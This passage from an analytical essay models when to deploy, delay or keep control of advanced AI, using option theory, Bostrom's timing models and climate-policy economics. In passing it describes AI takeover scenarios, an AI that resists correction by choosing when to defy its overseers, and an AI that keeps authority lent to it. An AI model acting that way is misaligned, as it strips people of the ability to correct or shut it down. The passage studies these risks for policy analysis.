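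| 8 | 0.56 | 627 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 598 |

As the date became more uncertain, the firm planned to launch earlier. The value of its opportunity went up and then down.

A firm about to launch cares mainly about whether the downturn will come in the next moment, since that is the danger it avoids by waiting a moment longer. Greater uncertainty about the downturn's date can move probability from the near future to the very distant future. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda proved that greater uncertainty brings the launch forward if and only if it lowers the hazard rate at the time the firm had planned to launch. Greater uncertainty can also reduce the opportunity's value, because the firm launches when it expects the best result, even if a loss is still possible, and a downturn soon after the launch can become more likely.

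For AI, this means that people deciding whether to wait need to know how likely they are to lose the option during the next period of waiting. One group of experts might expect people to lose the ability to correct AI in about 2040, while another thinks it could happen at any time between next year and the end of the century. The second group's greater uncertainty is not in itself a reason to act sooner or later.

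### What the formulas leave out

In all the triggers above, a lost option is worth zero. An owner who can no longer abandon a project still has the project, and in these models its value never becomes negative. But losing control of an AI could cause a large loss beyond that of the option itself.

Adding such a loss to the derivation makes a considerable difference. Suppose that losing control costs people an extra amount *L* when it happens, and that switching the AI off in time removes the risk. The trigger for abandoning becomes:

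*V*\* = β/(β − 1) × (*W* + *L* × *h*/(*r* + *h*))

With a salvage value of 100 and a hazard of 8 per cent, a loss of 50 raises the trigger from 67 to 89. A loss of 100 raises it to 111, so people should switch off an AI that seems worth 110 to them, even though they would recover only 100. The loss also counts against early deployment if deployment exposes people to it.

But losing one option may leave others. Nishihara models a firm that can choose between two projects and may lose one of them. The firm would still have the other, so its position would keep some value. People who lose the ability to retrain an AI might still be able to restrict what it can reach. New options can also appear. Nishihara found that the prospect of a second project could raise an option's value by almost half, and he used this to explain why some Japanese landowners leave farmland idle. They may be waiting for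 a change in planning rules that would let them build on it. Similarly, the prospect of better tools for correcting AI would be a reason to wait, if the existing tools last until the new ones arrive.

More seriously, Nishihara assumes the option disappears independently of the project's value, but people may be more likely to lose control of an AI as it gets worse. Suppose, in the earlier table, that the option to abandon is safe while the project is worth more than 80 and vanishes as soon as the project is worth less. A holder who sees no sign of danger and follows the rule for a permanent option will wait for the value to fall to 50, so the option is worth nothing to them. A holder who knew about the threshold would act at 80, and the option would be worth 16, compared with 25 if it were permanent. So if an AI has behaved well throughout, a long period without any loss of control is poor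 evidence that people can safely wait.

People may also raise the hazard by becoming more dependent on the system, or lower it by practising shutdowns. An AI that resists correction may choose when to resist. In finance, *Vulnerable European and American Options in a Market Model with Optional Hazard* (2022) identifies the worst case for the buyer of a vulnerable option as, essentially, a seller who can pick the best time to default. The AI equivalent would be a system that accepts every correction until the one that matters most. A constant hazard rate cannot represent this behaviour.

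Nobody has measured *s* for an advanced AI, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about the bad case. Researchers could estimate it better by training models to resist correction and then trying to correct them. If all thirty of thirty independent attempts succeeded, they could be about 95 per cent confident that correction works at least nine times in ten against models of that kind. They would still have to judge how closely those models resemble a more capable AI whose bad aims nobody intended.

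A rough estimate of *s* could settle some decisions. If keeping control means giving up 10 for a gain of 40*s*, people should keep it whether *s* is 0.5 or 0.9. The exact figure matters far more to overseers who already suspect that a running AI is bad. They should cancel it once the chance that it is bad reaches 50 per cent if *s* is 0.5, but wait until 83 per cent if *s* is 0.9.

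## What does delay itself destroy for good?

Delaying the deployment of an advanced AI may cause permanent losses, whereas an investor who waits a year loses only that year's income. Some people the AI could have saved will die in the meantime, and a war or pandemic that a safe AI could have prevented would also do irreversible harm.

How much these losses matter depends on whose interests count. An 80-year-old has a strong reason to want an AI that could cure the diseases of old age within five years. It will hardly matter to people born a thousand years from now whether their ancestors got that AI in 2030 or 2060, provided humanity survived the wait.

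### The patient and the operation

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that anyone who wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has to count these deaths, because such an AI could speed up medical research enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

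His first model compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

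(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The general condition allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

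| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Limit on *x* if life is no better | If life is twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The bottom row covers the case where AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because ageing is harder to reverse. The 97 per cent therefore depends heavily on the assumed medical gains.

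These deaths count mainly against the option to wait. People who deploy an AI and keep the power to correct it can still use it to look for cures, so keeping that power causes deaths only to the extent that oversight slows the work. That could still be many deaths. If oversight delayed a treatment by a month, about 5 million people would die in that month, though the treatment wouldn't have saved all of them.

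### When to stop waiting

The main reason to delay deployment is that it may become safer, and a choice between now and never leaves this out. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. Let *m* be the background risk per year, let *r* now be the risk that deployment ends in catastrophe, and let *d* be the yearly rate at which safety work reduces *r*.

1. The chance of surviving without advanced AI until time *t* is e^(−*mt*).
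2. The chance that deployment then goes well is 1 − *r*, where *r* shrinks in proportion to e^(−*dt*).
3. The chance of a good outcome is the product, e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *r*).
4. Waiting a little longer makes deployment safer at the rate *d* × *r*. It also exposes people to the background risk, which costs them *m* × (1 − *r*), since they lose only the launches that would have succeeded.
5. The best moment comes when the gain equals the cost, *d* × *r* = *m* × (1 − *r*), which gives

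   *r* = *m*/(*m* + *d*)

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety improves at 10 per cent a year, people should deploy when the risk of doing so has fallen to about 1 per cent.

What *m* measures depends on whose survival is at stake. For humanity, it is the yearly chance of extinction. For one person, it is the yearly chance of dying from any cause, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 per cent for someone with an average of 40 years left. The same formula then gives a threshold of 20 per cent. Suppose that deploying today would carry a 20 per cent risk:

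| | Survival of humanity (*m* = 0.1%) | Survival of one person (*m* = 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment risk at the best moment | 1% | 20% |
| Best delay | 30 years | None |
| Chance of a good outcome from deploying now | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a good outcome from deploying in 30 years | 96% | 47% |

A delay that greatly improves humanity's prospects can nearly halve those of the average living person. Both columns use the same estimates of how dangerous the AI is and how fast it is getting safer, so better information about AI wouldn't settle this disagreement.

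### Bostrom's delays for people now alive

Bostrom asks how long people should wait if they want to maximise their own expected years of life. His model also counts the years they live before the launch, which changes the rule only slightly. They should launch when the risk *r* has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *d*). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19 per cent.

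The table gives the best delay for various starting risks. The 31.4-year figure comes from Bostrom's formula because his own table has 14.3 there, apparently repeated by mistake from the neighbouring cell.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
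| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

If safety improves very quickly, people don't need to wait long. If it hardly improves, waiting gains them little, so they may as well take the risk while they are alive to benefit. The longest delays make sense when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

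He then changes what people value. Someone who discounts future years at 3 per cent cares much less about living to 1,400. On his figures, such a life is worth only about 1.8 times as much as one with 40 years left, instead of 35 times, so this person should be less willing to gamble. If life after the launch is also twice as good, each year of waiting costs more, and the delays shorten again. The last version adds a dislike of risk. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. With a tenth of the risk removed each year, the delays are:

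| What people value | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Years discounted at 3% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Discounted, and life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| The same, with a dislike of risk | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

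Some risks are too high to justify launching, however good life would be afterwards. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and a tenth of the risk removed each year, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34 per cent, because waiting improves their chance of reaching that life.

One assumption probably makes the delays too short. The models treat a person's risk of death as a constant 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day in a world of about 8 billion people is only about 0.8 per cent a year. The averages agree over a lifetime because risk rises steeply with age, but far fewer people alive today will die in the next ten years than this assumption implies. Using 0.8 per cent in Binder's formula, with safety improving at 10 per cent a year, lowers the risk threshold for launching from 20 per cent to about 7. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, people would then wait almost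 ten years instead of launching at once. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will age in the meantime, but it would still be several years.

### Pausing once the system exists

Safety work may go faster when researchers can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available from any pause between then and deployment. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until AGI arrives. The rate then rises to 70 per cent a year for about four months and falls to 25 per cent for the next year. It returns to 5 per cent for five years, then stays at 2 per cent.

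If launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk, the best pause in this scenario is about nine months. For a starting risk of 50 per cent it is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two periods of rapid progress, and for 80 per cent it is 2.2 years. If people could also speed up development, then at a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent they should skip the five years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a pause before launch.

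This is dependent learning, as in the offshore oil example. But the rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and his case for hurrying depends on them. If safety work didn't speed up when the system arrived, people would have no safety reason to get it sooner. A system under evaluation can also do harm, as in the Hugging Face incident.

Bostrom allows for the world becoming more dangerous during the pause. If everyone's risk of death doubled once AGI was available, for instance because weaker AI systems had helped people make biological weapons, the best pause at a starting risk of 80 per cent would fall from 2.2 years to 1.3. If better medicine instead lowered people's risk of death once AGI was available to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 per cent would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3.

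In his most elaborate model, the system's initial risk is unknown and could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they remove another fifth of the risk, and a system with a 30 per cent risk, for example, fails 30 per cent of the time.

Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at finer distinctions. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5 per cent or 80 per cent, an average of 42.5. Passing one test lowers the average to 18 per cent, and failing raises it to 76. But if the two possibilities are 10 and 20 per cent, a pass only lowers the average from 15 per cent to 14.7.

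Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause before launch. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10 per cent a year until then, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3, and the average risk at launch falls from 15.1 per cent to 11.5. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people can launch the systems that keep passing. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 per cent to 16.9, but people are still better off overall.

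Bostrom adds that all these gains from testing depend crucially on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results affect deployment decisions. As with the option to correct, a company may lack the will to stop, especially if a rival is about to launch, and a regulator may lack the power. If the launch would go ahead on the planned date whatever the tests showed, the people waiting for it would have suffered from the delay and gained nothing from the testing.

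### Who gets the extra years?

The models assume that a successful launch gives everyone a long life, but a rejuvenation treatment might reach only those who could afford it. If a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 per cent to 77. If only one person in a hundred got them, the limit would be 25 per cent, and for anyone who could expect no benefit it would be zero.

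Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose, more to gain and, if they are old or sick, less time to wait. On this view, a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour a shorter delay. But the poor have more to gain only if the benefits reach them, and his paper sets aside most questions about who would benefit.

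Bostrom also considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. This view would favour much longer delays, since the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. He suspects that people find it plausible because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which he assumes AI would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

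Anti-ageing treatments might also extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that effective ones could justify a much later launch. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they would face a lower risk of dying during a 50-year wait than they now face during a ten-year one. He tests how a fall in mortality would change the best length of pause, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, so his main results leave out what might be the best reason to wait.

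### Children and consent

Most people care about more than how long they live. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

Häggström also objects that some of Bostrom's results favour an immediate launch at a 95 per cent risk. Only the simplest models give this result, because they assume that safety doesn't improve and that a year of life counts the same whenever it comes. With discounting at 3 per cent, the model favours never launching at that level of risk unless safety improves. Häggström's broader objection still holds, since the more cautious versions favour launching at risks of around 20 per cent.

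A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objected that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to have happy lives, which is a reason to launch sooner. In the paper, he guesses that the two kinds of concern roughly cancel out.

These concerns may cancel out in a model that counts every year of life equally. In such a model, a grandparent who dies before the launch loses the chance of 1,400 more years, and that loss counts as much as a child's. But many families would probably think it more important for a child to grow up than for a grandparent to reach 1,000. For these families, the concerns don't balance, and a launch that puts the child at risk needs a stronger justification than the models require. The models also leave out parents' hopes for grandchildren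 who haven't been born yet.

A surgeon is also supposed to get the patient's consent. Häggström would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. When a commenter suggested that the surgery analogy gave the patient no say, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. The models could be useful in that way, but nobody has proposed how 8 billion people would decide. Requiring consent for a launch but not for a delay also favours delay, because those who would die during it may not have agreed to it either.

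The deepest disagreement is about leaving out future generations. Bostrom deliberately adopts a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Another commenter compared this to asking what people should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing others to avoid it, and asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. In the simplest model, any generation that saw a 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years would have had reason to stake everyone's life on it, and its descendants might never have existed.

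Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" that weighs several ethical theories, so its implications are worth working out. Häggström regards such disclaimers as Bostrom's way of avoiding responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Bostrom accepted that people might plausibly quote the paper loosely as support for going faster. He also writes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

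A footnote in the paper shows how much the person-affecting view leaves out. According to the footnote, the risk in the models can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The models therefore give the same score to a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and to one that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest very long lives. Both are appalling, but the second would leave about 240 million people, who could have children.

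### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, counted everyone who might ever live. On this view, as he summarises it, even a very long delay in developing technology can be best if it lowers existential risk, the risk of humanity's extinction or permanent ruin.

Suppose that humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives the arrival of AI, and that delay shortens this period without changing anything else. A one-year delay then destroys a billionth of the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, on average, which would be worth a delay of 10 million years. In this calculation, the 62 million deaths each year carry almost no weight, and almost the only reason not to wait is the risk that humanity goes extinct in the meantime.

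Binder's formula measures that danger. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, so nobody who cared about the far future would wait 10 million years. They would deploy once the risk from deployment had fallen to 1 per cent, or to about 9 per cent if the background risk were 1 per cent a year. Bostrom mentions Aschenbrenner's argument that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. On this argument, faster growth could improve the chance of long-run survival by getting humanity through this period sooner, even if it increased the risk in the near term.

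Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. He wrote in a 2016 book that the prospect of politicians taking such a claim about the far future literally made him extremely uneasy. He is even more uneasy about the 2026 paper, whose calculations about people now alive point the other way.

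Counting future people doesn't by itself settle whether to delay AI. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the risk from AI with that of an asteroid strike. A massive asteroid would kill everyone and rule out any future civilisation, whereas an AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own. A utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible no matter who has it, would have to ask how good those AIs' lives would be before deciding how much had been lost.

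Most people would regard humanity's extinction as a terrible loss whatever came after it. Even a utilitarian has good reason to wait, since nobody knows whether the AIs would be conscious, let alone happy, and research might help answer that. But the essay's distinction weakens the claim that anyone who takes future welfare seriously must favour a long delay.

### Could human control lock in poor values?

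Delay can also do permanent damage through the institutions that enforce it. Bostrom warns that a government might need a powerful control apparatus to stop people from developing AI, which could push the future toward totalitarianism. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban if the people in charge decided to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. They would always have personal reasons to wait if their successors, like them, were neither very old nor very sick.

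A broader argument applies to human control itself, including control of an AI that is already running. If humans are as selfish and closed-minded as the critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues suggested, prolonged human control could make humanity's worst values permanent:

1. The people in control of advanced AI may have poor values, as powerful people in the past often did.
2. Advanced AI could help them stay in power and suppress opposition.
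3. Longer lives could remove one of the usual ways in which values change, the replacement of one generation by the next.
4. So a society that keeps control of AI in order to avoid a permanent mistake could make one anyway, by never letting anything wiser take over.

The argument challenges the option argument's assumption that people who keep control will hand it over once an AI proves good. In the running example, keeping control was worth 80, all of it from the cases where the AI proved good. If the people in charge turned down a good AI half the time, and gained nothing when they did, keeping control would be worth only 40, the same as an immediate handover. If they turned it down more often, society would do better to hand over control at once, at least on these figures.

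Humans have improved their values before without help from any wiser being, as when many countries abolished slavery and gave women the vote. But those changes took centuries and came too late for the people who had already died without them. If people today are making a mistake of the same size, perhaps in how they treat farmed animals, many of its victims will also die before human opinion changes.

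But the second premise is about a small group that can't be removed, not human control in general. A society in which many people share power and can vote out their leaders keeps some ability to correct its own values. Permanently handing authority to an AI would give up that ability, and somebody would first have to judge that the AI's values were better. Those judges would be the same people whose values the argument distrusts. If their values are poor, they may well choose an AI that shares them.

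A reversible transfer of power would avoid this dilemma. A handover is irreversible by definition, but a society could instead grant an AI authority for a fixed term and then decide whether to renew it. The society could then benefit from the AI's judgement without having to trust it forever.

Authority lent to an AI may be hard to get back. An AI with good values would probably return it when asked, but one with bad values might not, so people could most easily take the authority back when they had no need to. Even with a good AI, people might lose the skills they needed to resume control. A city could reasonably lend an AI control of its buses for a year, since it could hire people to run them again. A country that lent an AI command of its army would have much less reason to expect to get it back.

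## How should the two kinds of irreversible loss be counted together?

Keeping control of AI can prevent a permanent handover to a bad AI, but delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the deaths of people a good AI would have saved. Economists faced a similar conflict in climate policy, because emissions are hard to reverse and the money spent on cutting them is hard to recover. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, noted that about 22 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years. It also warned that investments in low-emission technology could become "stranded" if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

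Deploying an AI resembles emitting greenhouse gases, because it brings immediate benefits and may do irreversible harm. Holding an AI back resembles paying to cut emissions, because people can't recover what they gave up if the danger turns out to have been small.

### What climate economists found

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's work seemed to imply that a government expecting to learn more about global warming should emit less in the meantime. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out that the same expectation is also a reason to spend less on pollution control, since the equipment may turn out to be a waste. In his 1992 model, faster learning calls for lower emissions today if none of the cost of control is sunk, but it can call for either higher or lower emissions if some of the cost is sunk.

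Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, added learning to an existing model of global warming. They found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less now if they expect better information about the damage. One possible reason is that bad news would rarely make people want negative emissions. If they can respond by cutting later emissions, their earlier emissions haven't removed an option they would have used. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, replied that the case for early caution holds more widely than economists generally recognise.

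People's attitude to risk also matters. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society that consumes a product now and finds out later how toxic it is. Better research will let the society match its later consumption to the danger. It will then be better off later, so it has less reason to limit consumption now. But its later exposure to the danger will also vary more, because it will consume heavily after good news, and this gives a prudent society a reason to consume less now. With a standard type of preferences, the second effect is stronger only if relative risk aversion is below 1, which means that a 1 per cent rise in consumption matters more to people as they get richer. Published estimates of relative risk aversion ranged from 0.1 to 100.

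In their numerical example, news will move the chance of the more serious damage from 50 per cent to either 70 or 30. If risk aversion is 0.5, the prospect of this news reduces consumption today from 10 units to 4 if the society can later remove what has built up, and to less than 2 if it can't. If risk aversion is 2 and the society can remove what has built up, the same prospect increases consumption today.

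*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) applies to pollution the kind of investment model used earlier to calculate triggers for options that may vanish. In its example, stopping a source of pollution costs an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year, though this figure may rise or fall. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors stopping the pollution at once, because the damage is already above the threshold of $16 a ton. Pindyck's rule is to wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, or about $60 if it is twice as volatile.

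Longer-lasting harm calls for earlier action. In a version of Pindyck's model where the future amount of pollutant is uncertain, the planner acts at about 13 million tons if 2 per cent of the pollutant decays each year, but at 6.7 million if none does. In both cases, greater uncertainty still delays action more. Pindyck explained that adopting a policy commits society to a whole future course of emissions, whereas a short wait adds only the emissions from that period. He accepted that treating the policy's entire cost as sunk might be extreme.

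With AI, launching more often commits people than waiting does. A launch may commit them to everything the system goes on to do, while waiting a month usually loses them only that month's benefits. Pindyck's reasoning for delaying climate policy would therefore favour delaying a launch, unless an event during that month, such as a rival's launch, could permanently decide the outcome.

*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) found that the answer depends on the cost of acting later. If pollution control is cheap, society can pollute more today than it would if nothing were irreversible, because it can rely on adopting a policy later. If control is expensive, society should pollute less. Similarly, people can take more risk in deploying an AI early if they can correct it easily and reliably.

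### Rules for counting

Together, the two kinds of loss can therefore favor either more or less early action, depending on how long the harm lasts, how much of the cost people can recover, what they can still do later, and how they feel about risk. But the climate debate suggests a way to work out the net effect in a particular case.

Planners should compare policies that include a plan for responding to news. A policy of waiting, for example, has to specify what would end the wait. The OECD chapter on quasi-option value sets out this comparison as a decision tree. The planner works out the best response to each possible piece of news, averages the results, and compares that average with the value of building now.

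Losses from delay belong in the tree as outcomes, in the cases where they happen. Suppose a delay destroys a tenth of a good AI's value, or 10 in the running example. People lose this only if the AI is good, which has probability 0.8, so the average loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Calculating a separate premium for keeping options open and then subtracting the full 10 would overstate the loss from waiting.

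An analyst can also easily count the value of learning twice. In the running example, the 80 that people can expect from free control that never fails already includes a quasi-option value of 40. Adding another 40 for "flexibility" would give 120, which is more than even a perfectly informed society could expect. The OECD chapter warns of a similar mistake in environmental economics, where people often treat quasi-option value as if it were a component of an asset's total value.

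Finally, planners should treat both launching an AI and withholding it as acts that close some choices. A launch may end people's ability to correct the AI, and patients who die during a delay lose all their choices. The phrase "keeping our options open" can make withholding an AI sound like doing nothing.

### Three policies compared

In the running example, the AI is good with probability 0.8 and worth 100, or bad and worth −200. People can choose among three policies:

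1. **Handover.** They give the AI authority at once, for an expected value of 40.
2. **Deploying under correction.** They release the AI but keep the power to stop it. This adds 40*s* to the value of a handover, as shown earlier, so the policy is worth 40 + 40*s*, less the cost of control.
3. **Holding back.** They keep the AI out of use for one period, learn whether it is good, and deploy it only if it is. If the delay destroys a share *k* of the AI's value for good, this is worth 0.8 × 100 × (1 − *k*), or 80(1 − *k*).

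Deploying under correction beats handover when 40*s* is more than control costs. If control is free, holding back beats deploying under correction when

80(1 − *k*) > 40 + 40*s*, which means *k* < (1 − *s*)/2

On average, people lose 40(1 − *s*) through failed corrections if they deploy early, and 80*k* through delay if they hold back. If correction works nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9), they should hold back only if the delay destroys less than 5 per cent of the AI's value (*k* < 0.05). If it works half the time, the threshold rises to 25 per cent.

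If control lowers the outcome's value by 10, both limits rise by 12.5 percentage points, because people who already know that the AI is good don't need control and so avoid that loss. Handover is the best of the three policies only if control lowers the outcome's value by more than 40*s* and the delay would destroy more than half of the AI's value.

The limits also depend on the odds. If the chance of a bad AI is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and correction works half the time, the most that people should be willing to lose through delay falls from 25 per cent to about 11.

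### If people can't learn without deploying

Holding back is worth 80(1 − *k*) only if people can find out whether the AI is good without using it. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms only from real-world use, society should generally adopt AI faster to discover the harms sooner. The case is stronger if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives job losses as an example of a harm that is hard to assess before deployment.

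Let *q* be the chance that people learn the truth during the delay. If they don't learn it, they deploy under correction anyway, one period late. Holding back is then better than deploying at once when

*k* < *q*(1 − *s*)/2

With *s* at 0.5, the limit on *k* falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent if there is only a one-in-five chance of learning anything. If there is no chance of learning, the limit is zero, and a delay followed by deployment is never an improvement, however unreliable correction is. A low *s* therefore weakens Gans's case for learning by deployment, since people may be unable to act on what they learn, but it doesn't make a delay in which they learn nothing any more useful.

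People may be able to learn from limited use, like the firms that run pilots in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. Suppose society runs a pilot at a tenth of full scale, that this always reveals the truth, and that *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.1. The pilot avoids a tenth of the loss from delay, reducing it from 8 to 7.2. It also exposes people to a tenth of the damage from failed corrections, or 2 out of 20. The pilot is worth 80 − 7.2 − 2 = 70.8, compared with 60 for deploying in full.

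That calculation assumes that a small pilot can do only a little damage. This might be true of a faulty tutoring program in ten schools, but it would not be true of an AI that could copy itself onto other computers. If the pilot carried the full risk, it would be worth only 52.8, less than deploying in full.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also favour a middle course in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society learns about a technology's risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly.

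The tree should also include the risks of learning before release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how to pace AI development, shows that a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe exactly when it reduces later danger by more than the danger people face while learning. In one scenario, a pause at a stage called the Automated Coder reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 15 per cent, and no later pause does better. But the scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage and that its findings apply fully to later models. If stronger models make the research more productive, or if early findings go out of date, a later pause could be better, though people would be unprotected until then.

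### If a rival may deploy first

Holding back also works less well if somebody else may deploy in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that a rival does so, and suppose that the rival hands over authority at once to an AI with the same odds, for a result worth 40. If people are otherwise sure to learn the truth, holding back is worth

(1 − *p*) × 80(1 − *k*) + 40*p*

The table compares this with deploying under correction, assuming that control itself doesn't reduce the value. Deploying under correction is worth 76 if *s* is 0.9, 60 if it is 0.5, and 48 if it is 0.2. Handover is worth 40, so it is never the best choice.

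| Share of value lost (*k*) | Chance that a rival deploys (*p*) | Value of holding back | Better policy if *s* = 0.9 | Better policy if *s* = 0.5 | Better policy if *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 79.2 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| 1% | 0.3 | 67.4 | Deploy | Hold back | Hold back |
| 1% | 0.6 | 55.7 | Deploy | Deploy | Hold back |
| 10% | 0 | 72.0 | Deploy | Hold back | Hold back |
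| 10% | 0.3 | 62.4 | Deploy | Hold back | Hold back |
| 10% | 0.6 | 52.8 | Deploy | Deploy | Hold back |
| 30% | 0 | 56.0 | Deploy | Deploy | Hold back |
| 30% | 0.3 | 51.2 | Deploy | Deploy | Hold back |
| 30% | 0.6 | 46.4 | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |

A rival is a strong reason to deploy only if correction works well. If *s* is 0.9, letting a careless rival go first lowers the value of the result from 76 to 40. If *s* is 0.2, the value falls only from 48 to 40, because the people who held back would probably have failed to control their own AI too.

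The rival's conduct matters as much as its speed. If the rival also deployed under correction, with the same chance of success, its launch would be worth as much as one's own, and *p* would no longer affect the comparison. The table also assumes that deploying first stops the rival from deploying. If the rival would deploy anyway, people would gain much less by hurrying. They also can't assume that *p* is small because the AI is dangerous, since *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that a catastrophe that would harm every competitor equally doesn't affect when they deploy.

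### What people disagree about

With both changes included, holding back is better when

*k* < ½ × [*q*(1 − *s*) − *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*)]

The survival probability *s* usually determines the answer, since it is the only quantity in both terms on the right. A higher *s* reduces what people gain by learning first and increases what they lose if a careless rival gets ahead of them.

For a short delay, the ethical dispute about *k* makes little difference to the decision. Someone who counts only people now alive might put *k* at about 0.8 per cent for a one-year delay, since roughly that share of them die each year. If nobody else will deploy and the year is sure to reveal the truth, this person should hold back unless *s* is above about 98 per cent. Someone who also counts future generations would set *k* far lower and hold back at almost any *s*. The dispute matters more for longer delays. If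 it took ten years to learn the truth, *k* would be nearly 8 per cent for the first person, who should then deploy if *s* is above about 85 per cent. The second person's *k* would still be tiny, so they should still hold back at almost any *s*.

Some well-known positions fit this scheme, although their defenders don't use these symbols. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect an AI takeover to be irreversible and see no room for trial and error in getting a powerful AI's goals right, which amounts to setting *s* to zero. They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk may prefer not to develop such an AI if the risk of extinction can't be cut to zero. This result changes only if growth can improve human welfare without limit.

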